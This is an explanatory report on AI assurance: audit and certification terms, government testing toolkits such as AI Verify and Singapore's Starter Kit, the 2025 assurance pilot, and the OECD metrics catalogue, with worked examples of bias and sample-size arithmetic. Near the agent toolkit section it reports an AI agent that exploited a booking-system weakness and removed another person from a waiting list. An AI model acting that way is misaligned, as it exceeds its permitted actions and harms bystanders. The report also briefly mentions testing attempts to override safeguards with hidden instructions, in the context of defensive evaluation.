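# The AI assurance industry: audit tools, trustworthiness metrics and the comparability of assessments

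## What AI assurance is and who provides it

AI assurance means assessing whether an AI system, or the organisation behind it, meets stated criteria, and telling others how far they can rely on the result. Its audience may include customers deciding whether to buy a product, regulators, insurers, and people whose job or loan applications an AI system has helped to decide. Professional services firms, testing laboratories, certification bodies and specialist start-ups sell assurance, and many developers do some of it themselves.

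The term "assurance" comes from accounting, where an independent accountant examines a company's financial statements so that investors don't have to rely on the company's word alone. Cyber security and quality management later adopted the practice. The first statements of AI principles created a need for it in AI, because a firm could endorse them without giving anyone a way to check its products. For example, in 2019 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries, adopted AI Principles that call for systems to be fair, transparent, robust and accountable, among other things.

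The British government made AI assurance a distinct area of policy. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government unit, began with a series of blog posts in 2021. One of them, *User needs for AI assurance* (2021), set out how the needs of those who develop, buy, use and regulate AI differ. That December, CDEI published a full plan, *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021). It divided the task into an information problem, which is finding out reliably whether a system deserves trust, and a communication problem, which is getting that evidence to people in a form they can use. In February 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a beginner's guide. *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) summarised assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating, and tied it to agreed standards: "without standards we have advice, not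 assurance". DSIT also keeps a collection of case studies, the *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*.

### One engagement, from claim to report

Suppose an employer wants to buy a tool that scores applicants on their CVs and cover letters, and the vendor claims the tool is fair. CDEI adopted the accounting profession's list of five things an assurance engagement needs: three parties, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a conclusion.

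The three parties are the vendor, who answers for the tool; the assessor; and the employer, who will rely on the result. The assessor must be able to identify and measure the subject matter consistently, and "fair" is too vague for that. So the vendor restates the claim in a testable form, saying that the tool passes women and men to interview at similar rates.

The criterion sets how similar the two pass rates must be. It can come from a law, a technical standard, a contract or a firm's own policy. For example, a contract might require the women's pass rate to be at least nine-tenths of the men's. In ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this kind of work, the requirements are set before an audit starts. Otherwise, an assessor could pick the threshold after seeing the numbers and reach either verdict. DSIT leaves the choice of a bias measure to one kind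 of standard and the acceptable amount of bias to another, and an assessor needs both to reach a verdict.

The assessor then gathers evidence by running the tool on 2,000 past applications, half from women and half from men. The tool passes 240 women and 300 men, so the metric, a ratio of selection rates, is 24% divided by 30%, or 0.80. Accountants ask both whether there is enough evidence and whether it is the right evidence. Two thousand applications may be enough but still be the wrong ones if they all came from graduates applying to a bank and this employer hires warehouse staff.

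The tool does not meet the criterion, because 0.80 is below 0.90. The assessor then has to report this to people who did not take part in the assessment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable models, calls for a report to give its scope, the level of confidence it supports, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, the conditions under which the conclusions hold, and recommended repairs. Readers tend to skip the conditions, but if the vendor retrains the tool next month, the 0.80 applies only to the old version.

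An unfavourable finding does not always end the sale. In an example from the UK government's *Responsible AI in Recruitment* (2024), a buyer of such a tool asks the vendor for a bias audit covering sex, ethnicity, age and disability. The audit shows that the tool may disadvantage disabled and neurodivergent applicants. The vendor discloses this and agrees to repeat the audit every six months, and the buyer goes ahead but sends everyone who declares a disability to a human reviewer. The tool still scores applicants who do not disclose a disability, which the buyer tries to address by telling applicants about the AI and the alternative route.

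### Five words for five products

A vendor's sales pack may mention evaluation, audit, certification, attestation and accreditation almost interchangeably. For the screening tool they would produce quite different documents.

| Activity | What the employer would get |
|---|---|
| Evaluation | Test results, such as pass rates of 24% for women and 30% for men |
| Audit | A reasoned conclusion on whether the tool, or the vendor's way of running it, meets stated criteria |
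| Certification | An independent body's statement that the tool, or the vendor's management system, meets a named standard |
| Attestation | An accountant's signed opinion on the vendor's claims about its own controls, for instance over who can see applicants' data |
| Accreditation | Nothing about the tool itself: a recognised authority's confirmation that the certifier or laboratory is competent and impartial |

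Standards bodies use the term "conformity assessment" for any activity that helps to show whether something meets specified requirements, including testing, inspection and certification. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US standards agency NIST, describe these activities as a sequence. Someone sets a requirement, someone gathers evidence by testing, inspection or audit, someone decides whether the evidence is good enough, and someone then issues a statement. A laboratory that only tests an AI tool carries out only the second step. After the statement is issued, repeat checks, which Carnahan and Phelps call surveillance, keep it valid.

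Even specialists use these terms differently. ISO/IEC defines "attestation" as any statement that requirements have been met, which includes both a vendor's own declaration and a certificate. Accountants use the word more narrowly, for a signed opinion. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, reserves "audit" for a check on a system's outcomes, usually after release, and uses "assurance" for work that also examines how people built the system and continues throughout its life. The paper acknowledges that other researchers call all of this auditing. The safest course for a buyer is to ignore what a report is called and look for its criterion and conclusion.

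### Who assesses, and what they assess

Who performs an assessment matters as much as what it is called. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, an assessment is first-party if the vendor tests its own tool or brings in a consultant who works under the vendor's control. It is second-party if the employer tests the tool or hires someone to do so, because the employer has an interest as a user. A third party is independent of the vendor and has no user interest. The definitions even count a regulator that enforces consumer protection law as a second party, because it represents users.

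Kim and colleagues define a third party differently, as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, this would include another department of the same company. Two reports labelled "third-party" can therefore differ a good deal in independence. CDEI thought outside providers were necessary because there are business interests throughout the supply chain, so in many cases neither a vendor's assessment nor a customer's gives others enough reason for trust. Self-assessment is still useful because nobody has better access to the tool than the people who made it.

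Assessments also differ in what they assess. DSIT distinguishes a model, such as GPT-4, from the system built on it that makes it usable, such as ChatGPT. The screening vendor may well license a language model from another company, add instructions and a scoring scheme, and sell the result as an application. The employer then chooses the score above which applicants get an interview. Moving that cut-off can change the ratio between women's and men's pass rates even if the model stays the same, so testing the model alone could not have answered the employer's question.

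An assessment of the vendor's management covers who approves changes to the tool, who handles complaints and whether anyone retests the tool after an update. A vendor with excellent procedures can still have a tool that marks women down, and one whose tool does well today may have no procedure for noticing when that changes. Kim and colleagues assess both the procedures and the tool's performance because, they argue, each gives an incomplete signal. They acknowledge that they have not shown that good process causes good outcomes, but treat it as a widely accepted premise.

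Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of judging a whole from a test of one part. Carnahan and Phelps make a similar point about a coffee pot. A standard that covers the cord but not the heating element is not enough to establish whether the pot is electrically safe.

### The organisations involved

The chain starts with developers, who build models and applications, and ends with deployers, such as the employer, who use them. There may be several more firms in between, each relying on what the one before it has disclosed. The British technology trade association techUK points out in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* that most organisations buy AI rather than build it. This makes the purchase an important time to ask questions. techUK also reports that investors now require assurance evidence before they commit money and that insurers consider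 assurance practices when they decide on cover.

Assurance providers come in several kinds. Testing firms measure what a system does. Auditors judge a system or a firm against criteria, often using test results as evidence. Certification bodies issue certificates against published standards. Accreditation bodies check that certifiers and laboratories are competent to do their work. Britain's accreditation body, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), is developing accreditation for the bodies that certify AI management systems.

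Standards bodies write the shared definitions, test methods and requirements that all of these work from. The main international ones are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and Britain's national body is the British Standards Institution (BSI). Regulators apply the law in their own fields and may inspect firms themselves. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, for instance, writes guidance on AI and data protection and assesses whether organisations comply.

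One organisation can hold more than one of these roles. BSI works on standards and also sells a service that tests algorithms and datasets. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) gives this service as an example of testing supported by technical standards. CDEI gave affected individuals, such as the applicants at the end of this chain, no part in showing that a system is trustworthy. Its table of who has to demonstrate what to whom records only that they need to understand enough about the system to exercise their rights.

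### When two vendors both have a good report

Suppose two vendors offer screening tools and each shows the employer a favourable report. One report is a laboratory's finding that women and men pass at similar rates, and the other is a certificate for the vendor's management system. Both may be accurate, but the employer still cannot tell which tool is fairer. Each vendor also chose which assurance to commission, and CDEI warned in 2021 that firms could choose topics that helped their reputation.

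The harm goes beyond one bad purchase, because if customers cannot tell firms' safety claims apart, a careless firm gains an advantage by making claims similar to a careful firm's while spending less on safety work. Brundage and colleagues describe this problem for the largest developers, and the same reasoning applies to small vendors. Assurance can correct it only if its results are comparable, meaning that they address the same question and that readers know how the methods differ and can allow for those differences.

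Two assessments are comparable only if they concern the same property, for the same kind of people, at the same level (model, application or management). In another example from UK government guidance, a vendor claims that its interview transcription tool gets 97% of words right for native English speakers. The buyer has the tool tested on recordings of native and non-native speakers together. It scores 95%, above the buyer's human benchmark of 90%, and the buyer accepts this as slightly short of the claim. But the two figures describe different groups of speakers, and the buyer can't tell from the average how well the tool transcribes non-native speakers. If the 97% is true and non-native speakers supplied half the words in the test, the tool got 93% of their words right. If they supplied a tenth, it got only 77%, far below the benchmark.

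The reader needs to know the method used, including the data, the metric, the threshold, the version of the tool and the date. Two assessments do not have to use identical methods, because a reader who knows how they differ can allow for the difference. Sample size is one example. If the 24% and 30% pass rates in the earlier example came from 1,000 women and 1,000 men, the six-point gap is about three times its standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation in such a gap. With 100 of each, the same gap is about one standard error and could easily be due to chance. A reader who sees only "24% against 30%" in each report will give the two results equal weight.

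**Known assessor reliability.** Carnahan and Phelps say the value of a result depends on the impartiality, consistency and competence of the body that produced it, as well as on the activities it carried out and the standard it used. Consistency matters most directly for comparison. If nobody knows whether a different auditor would have reached the same conclusion from the same evidence about the screening tool, a pass from one firm and a fail from another may reflect the auditors more than the tools. DSIT's 2025 roadmap described the quality of the assurance on sale in Britain as "currently unclear".

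## Government toolkits for testing and self-assessment

Britain, the United States and Singapore have published free toolkits to make AI assurance easier to carry out and more consistent. A toolkit can be a library of examples, a questionnaire, a way of organising the work or software that runs tests. Using these toolkits is voluntary.

A shared toolkit might make it easier for the employer choosing between two screening tools to compare the vendors' results. That depends on how much the toolkit specifies, because two vendors who work from the same list of principles can still choose different data, metrics and thresholds.

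### Britain's case studies and questionnaire

The Portfolio of AI assurance techniques is a public online library of case studies, submitted by firms, that describe how they tested or reviewed an AI system. DSIT developed it, at first with techUK, for anyone who designs, deploys or buys AI. Readers can filter the case studies by sector, business function, technique and five principles (safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the ability to contest a decision). The eleven techniques include bias audits, impact assessments and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification.

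An employer could filter DSIT's collection for bias audits in human resources to see what other firms have tried, and an auditor could borrow a method from it. But the firms describe their own work, and inclusion doesn't mean that DSIT endorses a firm or its technique. Firms also have little reason to submit cases that went badly, so readers can't use the collection to estimate how often a technique fails.

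DSIT's other toolkit, *AI Management Essentials*, is a questionnaire about how a firm manages AI. DSIT aimed it mainly at small and medium-sized companies, which might struggle to work through the longer documents it draws on, such as the EU's AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. The questions include whether the firm keeps a record of its AI systems, assesses their risks and gives people a way to report problems. DSIT consulted on a draft from November 2024 to January 2025. The draft has no scoring, but DSIT planned to add a rating and recommended actions to the final version.

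An auditor could use the completed questionnaire as a list of documents to ask for. If a vendor answers that it keeps a record of its AI systems, the auditor can ask to see the record, so that the employer doesn't have to rely on the vendor's answer alone.

### How NIST organises the work

NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework divides the work into four functions, called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Under Govern, the screening vendor would decide who is responsible for the tool and write policies for them to follow. Under Map, it would describe where employers will use the tool, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Under Measure, it would choose metrics and test the tool. Under Manage, it would decide which problems to fix first and whether to release the tool.

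A firm that uses the NIST framework ends up with its own set of plans, test results and decisions, but NIST gives it no score. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024), a study of the tools that auditors use, credits the framework with covering safety, security, privacy and transparency as well as fairness, but calls its guidance on specific evaluation techniques "fairly broad". An auditor can still use the framework's four functions to look for gaps. For example, a vendor may have measured bias carefully but given nobody the authority to withdraw the tool.

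### AI Verify: a checklist and three kinds of test

Singapore has gone further in supplying actual tests. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) released AI Verify in 2022, and the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, now promotes it. AI Verify consists of software and a checklist covering eleven principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human oversight, and benefit to society and the environment.

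The screening vendor would start with the checklist. It lists several outcomes a firm should achieve under each principle, and processes for achieving each outcome. One outcome under safety is that firms regularly test for possible harms. The vendor states whether it follows each process and records its evidence, such as a written policy or a test log.

The vendor then loads its model and a set of test data into the software, which has technical tests for three of the eleven principles. For fairness, it compares the model's results across groups, such as women and men. For robustness, it alters the inputs slightly and measures how far performance falls. For explainability, it estimates which inputs most influenced the results. The software then combines the checklist answers and the test results in one report.

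IMDA designed these tests for models that sort or score things, and in 2025 it extended the checklist to generative AI. The report gives an auditor both a description of the vendor's procedures and some measurements, but the vendor picks the test data, and AI Verify has no pass mark.

IMDA and NIST have also published "crosswalks", documents that match parts of AI Verify to parts of the NIST framework. The first came out in 2023, and a second in 2025 covers generative AI. A crosswalk saves a firm that operates in both Singapore and the United States from doing the same paperwork twice. But it matches only requirements, so it doesn't make one firm's test result equivalent to another's.

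### Project Moonshot and the Starter Kit

Project Moonshot is the foundation's open-source software for testing large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind ChatGPT, and applications that use them. A tester connects the application and picks a dataset of prompts, which the software sends to the application before collecting the answers. An evaluator then marks each answer. The evaluator may be a simple rule, such as checking the answer against a key, or a judge model, which is another AI model told what counts as acceptable. A metric turns the marks into a score, such as the percentage of answers marked safe. Testers can also use Moonshot for red teaming, in which they try to provoke bad behaviour and change their approach as the application responds.

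IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) is the written guidance that goes with the software. IMDA published version 1.0 in January 2026 after consulting more than 60 companies. The kit names five risks and suggests ways to test for each. For some of them, it also lists "core benchmarks", ready-made tests that many firms could share.

| Risk | Suggested test of the application's answers | Core benchmark in version 1.0 |
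|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Ask questions inside its subject area, and check that it declines those outside | Sets on Singapore's law and on facts about Singapore and South-East Asia, all still in development |
| Bias in decision making | Compare outcomes between groups, or change one attribute of a person and run the case again | None |
| Undesirable content | Measure how often harmful content appears, how easily a user can elicit it and whether the application refuses too much | AILuminate, for Western contexts; regional sets in development |
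| Data leakage | Try to extract sensitive data | None |
| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | Try to override the safeguards, directly or with instructions hidden in a document | Several public sets, mainly as a source of attacks to adapt |

IMDA set no benchmark for bias because the definition of fairness and the characteristics that should count in a decision differ with each use. The two screening vendors would therefore each have to design a test, and IMDA gives them two methods. In parity testing, the vendor compares the pass rates of women and men. In perturbation testing, it changes only the name on a CV, from a man's to a woman's, and checks whether the score changes.

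The two methods can give different results. Suppose a tool lowers scores for gaps in employment, and more women than men have taken time out to raise children. Changing the name doesn't affect the score, so the tool passes the perturbation test, but women's pass rate is still lower. One vendor could report the perturbation result and another the pass rates, and both would have followed the Starter Kit.

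The firm identifies the risks that matter and sets a threshold for each. It then tests the application as a whole, followed by its individual parts where useful. Finally, it compares the results with the thresholds and decides what to fix. Testing the parts can expose faults that a correct answer hides, such as looking up the wrong documents. An outside auditor can test the parts only if the vendor gives access to them.

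IMDA describes an application that meets its thresholds as having achieved "baseline safety and reliability". It also says that no universal baseline can apply to all applications and that each organisation must set its own. It suggests comparing the application with, for example, human performance, similar products, the underlying model or the application's previous version. One vendor could therefore reach the baseline by doing better than human recruiters, and another by doing no worse than its application's previous version.

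IMDA advises firms to set thresholds before testing but allows them to adjust a threshold afterwards if they can justify it. For instance, a firm might accept more errors because it has since added a human check. This is reasonable for a firm improving its own product, but a buyer would need to see the original threshold, the new one and the reason for the change.

Singapore's government technology agency runs a testing service called Litmus for other public bodies. Litmus has 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95% safe answers, so an application could give 80 unsafe answers and still pass. A single failure of the most serious kind, such as harmful specialist advice, calls for investigation regardless of the overall score. Agencies can change the default pass mark, so even two applications that pass Litmus may have been held to different marks.

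#### How many prompts are enough?

The Starter Kit recommends at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. A human reviewer can manage that many, but the small numbers limit what a test with no failures can establish. An application that fails on one prompt in 20 has about a 21% chance of passing all of 30 independent prompts and almost no chance of passing all of 200.

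Detecting rare failures takes far larger tests, and IMDA's guidance understates how large. IMDA gives roughly 10,000 prompts as the number needed to detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence, a figure it took from an essay by one of the testing firms. If each prompt has a probability *p* of failing, the chance of at least one failure in *n* independent prompts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is about 63% for *p* = 0.0001 and *n* = 10,000. Reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000 prompts.

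### The 2025 pilot

Much of the Starter Kit came out of the Global AI Assurance Pilot, an exercise with real products that IMDA and the foundation launched in February 2025. The pilot brought together 17 organisations with generative AI applications and 16 specialist testing firms, one of which only gave advice. About half of the 33 were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places, including Britain, Germany and the US.

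AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) sets out the rules of the pilot. Each application had to be in use or being prepared for use, and an outside firm had to test the whole application, not just the model. The pilot did not include checks on management procedures. Of the 17 applications, 12 served an organisation's own staff and five served the public. Most either summarised documents or used retrieval-augmented generation, which means they looked up material in a company's files and answered from it.

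Each deployer began by naming the risks it cared about most. Inaccuracy was the most common, followed by breaches of industry rules and by harmful content, but specific concerns varied widely. The firm Fourtitude was concerned that its customer service chatbot might offend religious or racial sensitivities in Malaysia. Changi General Hospital in Singapore needed its AI summaries of medical reports to be accurate for each patient. The bank Standard Chartered had to keep AI-written client emails within the rules on investment advice. The testing firm Fairly measured bias in MIND Interview's tool for screening job candidates, using ratios of selection rates by sex, by race and by the two combined.

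Testers used public benchmarks in only five of the 17 cases, mainly for general risks such as toxic content. These benchmarks have no questions about a company's internal documents, so testers had to make or adapt their own test data, which participants in 13 cases found difficult. Most testers ran a few hundred test cases, though two ran tens or hundreds of thousands. Many projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks.

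Participants needed subject experts to pick the risks, choose or adjust metrics, label test data, check the automated marking and interpret the results. Most testers used judge models to mark answers, and most also had people review at least some of the marks. The professional services firm PwC, one of the testers, argued that people alone could not review enough answers, but that a judge model's reasoning is hard to inspect and depends heavily on its instructions.

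Some of the most useful findings concern metrics that look standard. "Faithfulness", for example, can mean the share of an application's statements that its source supports, or the share that its source does not contradict. If a summary makes ten statements, of which the source supports seven, contradicts one and does not cover two, its faithfulness is 70% on the first definition and 90% on the second. An average can also hide an error in the one fact that matters. A summary of a colonoscopy report might get nine out of ten facts right and still be useless because the one it gets wrong is the number of polyps.

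The pilot did not establish whether different testers would reach the same result. IMDA and the foundation never sought access to the test results, and the report describes no case in which two firms ran the same test on the same application. Two applications had two testing firms each, but the firms did different work. At Changi Airport, PRISM Eval attacked a chatbot to map its unsafe answers, while Guardrails AI simulated a wide range of ordinary users to find where the chatbot failed.

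Participants wanted more agreement than this. The report sums up their aim as "same system, two testers = same outcome", and in three cases they had trouble repeating results even within one project. They also asked for an accreditation scheme, from which the testing firms among them stood to gain customers, but which would also help buyers know which firms are competent.

### What the sandbox has added

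The pilot became a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in 2025. Participants do the testing in their own computer systems rather than a shared one. They receive guidance, introductions and, in some cases, help with the cost.

IMDA's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) requires participants to publish the application's use and design, the risks they considered, the tests, the metrics and how they decided what counted as a good result. The test results stay between the deployer and the tester unless one of them asks to share them. Participants receive no certificate and don't have to use the Starter Kit or Moonshot, though IMDA asks them to explain which parts they left out.

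By late 2026 the AI Verify Foundation was also inviting applications that use AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. It was asking each pair of firms to finish testing and publish a case study within three months. These case studies are useful to an auditor designing a similar test, but a buyer may not learn from them how well a vendor's product performed, even when they describe the testing in detail.

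*Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reports that IMDA released a separate Starter Kit for agents on 14 October 2026. Testers check an agent's final result, which tools it used, what information it opened and whether it kept within its permissions. This matters for comparison because two agents can complete the same task at the same rate while only one reads files it shouldn't. IMDA's chief executive mentioned an agent in Australia that was asked to book a gym class, found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waiting list.

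IMDA announced the first five accredited testing firms the same day: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five names had appeared among the pilot's testers, though PwC Singapore was listed only as PwC. Under the *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, the AI Verify Foundation checks a firm's finances, capacity and technical competence, using guidance such as the Starter Kit to assess competence. Accreditation lasts 12 months. It gives a buyer some reason to trust a tester, but does not require accredited testers to use the same metrics or thresholds.

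### What tools auditors have, and what they lack

Government toolkits are a small part of what auditors use. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues studied the wider supply of audit tools, in which they included software, checklists, guides and databases. They began in August 2022 with 148 tools from academic papers, news articles, government reports and existing lists. Further searches and leads brought the total to 390 by September 2023. They sorted the tools into seven stages of an audit. They also held 27 interview sessions with 35 practitioners, including people from technology companies, government, universities, charities and newsrooms.

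| Stage of the audit | What the tools help with | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Finding systems to audit and the harms they may cause | 43 |
| Standards identification and management | Choosing principles, criteria and checklists | 184 |
| Transparency infrastructure | Getting controlled access to a firm's models or data | 12 |
| Data collection | Gathering evidence independently, for example from a website | 42 |
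| Performance analysis | Measuring and explaining what a system does | 116 |
| Audit communication | Presenting results to others | 2 |
| Advocacy | Pressing for change after an audit | 13 |

The figures add up to more than 390 because some tools serve several stages. The paper's summary table has slightly different counts, but the imbalance is large by either count. Most tools help an auditor choose criteria or measure performance, and the toolkits from Britain, the US and Singapore mostly do the same. Only two help communicate the findings, and both are for displaying datasets. Ojewale and colleagues found no registry of audit reports where a buyer could compare two vendors.

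Practitioners were dissatisfied even with the stages that had many tools. The 184 standards tools included 75 statements of principles and similar documents, and only 8% of the 184 came with code or data. Interviewees found many of these tools too vague and complained that the more specific ones focused too much on fairness and too little on matters such as privacy. Some also doubted the validity of the methods in popular measurement tools. The study cites an earlier survey of 152 practitioners in which 62% used existing tools but only 7% used a standardised framework for the whole audit.

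Access to data was another common problem, because an auditor can't use a tool for measuring bias without data. One interviewee from a civil society group said that companies usually let in people "willing to say nice things" about the technology. Others collected data from outside the companies, which gave them more independence but took a lot of work and carried legal risk.

The survey has limits. The researchers recruited interviewees through their own professional networks, nearly all the tools were in English, and the search ended before Singapore released most of its tools for generative AI. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a later abstract on the same work, reports over 400 tools and still finds that they neglect harms discovery, communication and advocacy. It also describes tests in six languages that found large differences in how well language models performed. A vendor that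 has tested its screening tool only in English may therefore know little about how the tool treats applications in other languages.

There is also limited evidence that such tools improve AI products. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) reviewed 37 publications that discuss evaluations of these tools. Most focused on whether people found a tool easy to use and included little about whether it changed how developers built AI.

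### Would two vendors' results be comparable?

Suppose the employer asks both screening vendors to use a government toolkit. With the British portfolio, each vendor could pick a different technique from the library and describe it in its own way. With *AI Management Essentials*, both would answer the same questions, so the employer could at least set their answers side by side. But a cautious vendor might answer "no" where a more generous one answers "yes" about much the same practice, and nobody checks the answers. Two vendors following the NIST framework would organize their records under the same four headings but might not have run any of the same tests.

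AI Verify makes the two vendors' results more comparable, because the checklist questions are the same and the software calculates its metrics in a fixed way. The fairness figures would still come from different test data. The employer could compare them directly if it gave both vendors the same dataset and named the metric, but that comparability would come from the employer's instructions, not from AI Verify.

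Moonshot can produce comparable scores if both vendors run the same version of the same benchmark with the same evaluator and settings. By default, it uses a judge model called LlamaGuard-2-8B to score answers to AILuminate, a public benchmark of harmful requests. IMDA says this judge misses fewer unacceptable answers than the alternatives it considered. But users can substitute a different judge or rewrite its instructions, so two firms can report AILuminate scores from Moonshot that were judged differently. The employer also couldn't use scores for refusing harmful requests to determine which tool is fairer to applicants.

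By this criterion, none of the toolkits alone can make two vendors' bias results comparable, but they can still help each vendor find faults in its own product.

#### The case for flexibility

IMDA had good reasons for leaving so much open. A medical diagnosis tool needs to be more accurate than a general enquiries chatbot, so a single pass mark would be too lax for the first or too strict for the second. *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models*, from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, adds that a model with an excellent benchmark score may still fail once a firm connects it to its own data and safeguards. Requiring every vendor to run the same public benchmark could therefore produce comparable scores that don't measure what the buyer needs to know.

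A broad framework can also lead an auditor to a harm that nobody has a metric for yet. CDT (2025), an American technology policy non-profit, considers frameworks helpful when the possible harms are wide-ranging and uncertain, but says a defined metric or requirement can be highly persuasive in getting a firm to act. A toolkit with only a metric would give vendors little reason to look for harms it doesn't measure.

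These are strong arguments against one fixed test for every application, but they are weaker where two products do the same job for the same kind of buyer, as the screening tools do. The vendors could each run whatever extra tests suit their design and still share a small set of common tests, with the same applicants, metric and rules for counting a pass. Ojewale and colleagues interviewed a practitioner at a large technology company who suggested something similar for regulation: a legal minimum firms must meet, more precise technical methods they should use, and best practices they could adopt.

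Reporting needs less flexibility than testing, because even vendors with quite different tests could disclose their methods in full, including the judge model and any change of threshold. Sandbox participants must already publish much of this, but without the results. Singapore may be moving towards firmer rules. Rajah & Tann Asia, a network of law firms, describes a testing standard that builds on AI Verify, the Starter Kit and the sandbox and should make results easier to reproduce and compare.

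In the meantime, an employer that wants comparable results can require the common core in its tender. It could have one testing firm run both tools on the same 2,000 past applications and report the same ratio for each. Testing each tool would take about 50 to 100 hours if the work took as long as many of the pilot's projects did.

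## The OECD catalogue and what its metrics measure

An employer that wants two vendors to run the same bias test has to name a metric. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, a free website, is one of the largest public collections of metrics. It has two main lists. The list of tools includes software, training courses, guidelines and standards. The list of metrics contains mostly formulas for measuring properties such as fairness, robustness and explainability. Users can also contribute "use cases", which describe how a tool or metric worked in practice.

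The OECD built the catalogue on its 2021 framework for comparing tools across different settings. The catalogue covers tools and practices for making AI trustworthy, but does not compare the AI products that firms apply them to.

### How an entry gets in

Anyone can submit a tool or metric, including the firm that sells it. For a metric, the OECD asks for a description of up to 1,000 words and at least one link, such as to a website or code repository. The OECD's permanent staff, the Secretariat, then reviews the submission.

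The OECD also collects entries automatically. Its software searches GitHub, where developers share code, for popular AI projects and adds them as technical tools. It measures popularity by how many users have bookmarked a project or copied it to work on. On the same page, the OECD gives the cut-off as the top 1% of projects in one passage and the top 10% for each AI principle in another. ChatGPT then labels each project with the principles it serves, the stage of development it suits and its intended users, and the labels are then reviewed.

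The published AI standards in the OECD catalogue come from the AI Standards Hub, a British programme that keeps a database of them. Khullar explains in *AI Standards Hub makes its AI standards available on the OECD Catalogue* that the hub leaves out standards still under development.

Many metrics came from Papers with Code, a website that linked research papers to their code, but it has probably stopped supplying new ones. Meta, which owned the site, shut it down in July 2025, though the OECD still describes it in the present tense. CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code*, a page from a would-be successor, adds that nobody maintains the interface through which other programs used to read the data. The archived data remain public, according to Coursera, so the OECD could still draw on old papers. One fairness entry gained three links in September 2025, but all three repeat papers it had already listed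 in April 2024. *Reviving Papers with Code*, by nielz_r of the open-source team at the AI company Hugging Face, describes an attempt to rebuild the site, but the OECD's description mentions only the original.

Twice a year, the OECD invites organisations to update their entries, and it removes any entry not updated for two years. This clears out abandoned projects, but an up-to-date entry can still describe a poor method.

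*A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the OECD catalogue held 938 tools on 17 July 2025, including 24 trust or quality marks, which are labels for systems that meet certain criteria. The OECD added at least 20 tools between 12 October and 12 November 2026, but it also removes old ones, so these figures don't give a current total. The catalogue's list of metrics is shorter. Its fifth page shows 20 metrics, so there are at least 100 if each earlier page also shows 20.

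The OECD interprets "tool" broadly. The autumn 2026 additions include a data protection checklist for companies in Qatar, a test of whether AI tutors teach some students better than others, and a beginner's program that compares approval rates between groups in a spreadsheet. Earlier that year, it listed an Amazon AI model and software that looks for unusual water use in Amazon's buildings.

More tools address transparency than any other objective, followed by fairness and robustness. Papademas and colleagues found far fewer tools for explainability, digital security and environmental sustainability. But they used the OECD's labels without checking them, so this pattern partly depends on how ChatGPT and the reviewers classified each tool.

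### Does the OECD vet the entries?

The OECD says its Secretariat "vets submissions to ensure accuracy and objectivity", but states in a disclaimer at the foot of the same page that the tools and metrics "are not vetted or endorsed by the OECD or its member countries".

Both statements could be true if the Secretariat checks that a description is fair but not that the method works. A buyer is unlikely to know the difference. A vendor could truthfully write in a sales pack that its bias metric appears in the OECD catalogue, and an employer could easily mistake the listing for approval.

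### What an auditor can learn from a metric entry

Two fairness entries show how much the contents vary. The first covers demographic disparity, a metric that compares a group's share of rejected applicants with its share of accepted ones. In the OECD's example, women make up 46% of the applicants a college rejects and 32% of those it accepts, so there is a disparity against women.

The second entry, from the OECD, covers "equal performance" in medical AI and is more detailed. It defines three versions of the metric, explains when a hospital might prefer each one, and warns that equal accuracy may not lead to equal health.

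| What an auditor needs | Demographic disparity | Equal performance |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Given, with an example from college admissions | Given, in three versions |
| Intended use | No advice beyond the example | Advice for medical decisions |
| Threshold | None | None |
| Population to test | Any two groups, such as men and women | Patients in a protected group and other patients |
| Test data | None | None |

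By the definition of demographic disparity, even 46% against 45% counts, and without a threshold an auditor can't tell whether the gap matters.

The choice of population can also change the result. Suppose an employer uses one tool to select half of all applicants for warehouse jobs and a tenth for office jobs. Within each kind of job, it selects women and men at the same rate. If 200 women and 800 men apply to the warehouse, and 800 women and 200 men apply to the office, the tool selects 180 women and 420 men overall. An auditor would find a large disparity after pooling the applicants, but none within each kind of job. The pooled disparity may still reflect a problem, such as the way the employer advertises its jobs, but the tool would not be the cause.

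The use cases linked to the equal performance entry do little to fill these gaps. They include papers on forecasting company earnings, recognising objects in images and a model that writes computer code. The earnings paper appears five times. Automatic matching probably produced these links, and an auditor looking for a worked hospital example would have to search elsewhere.

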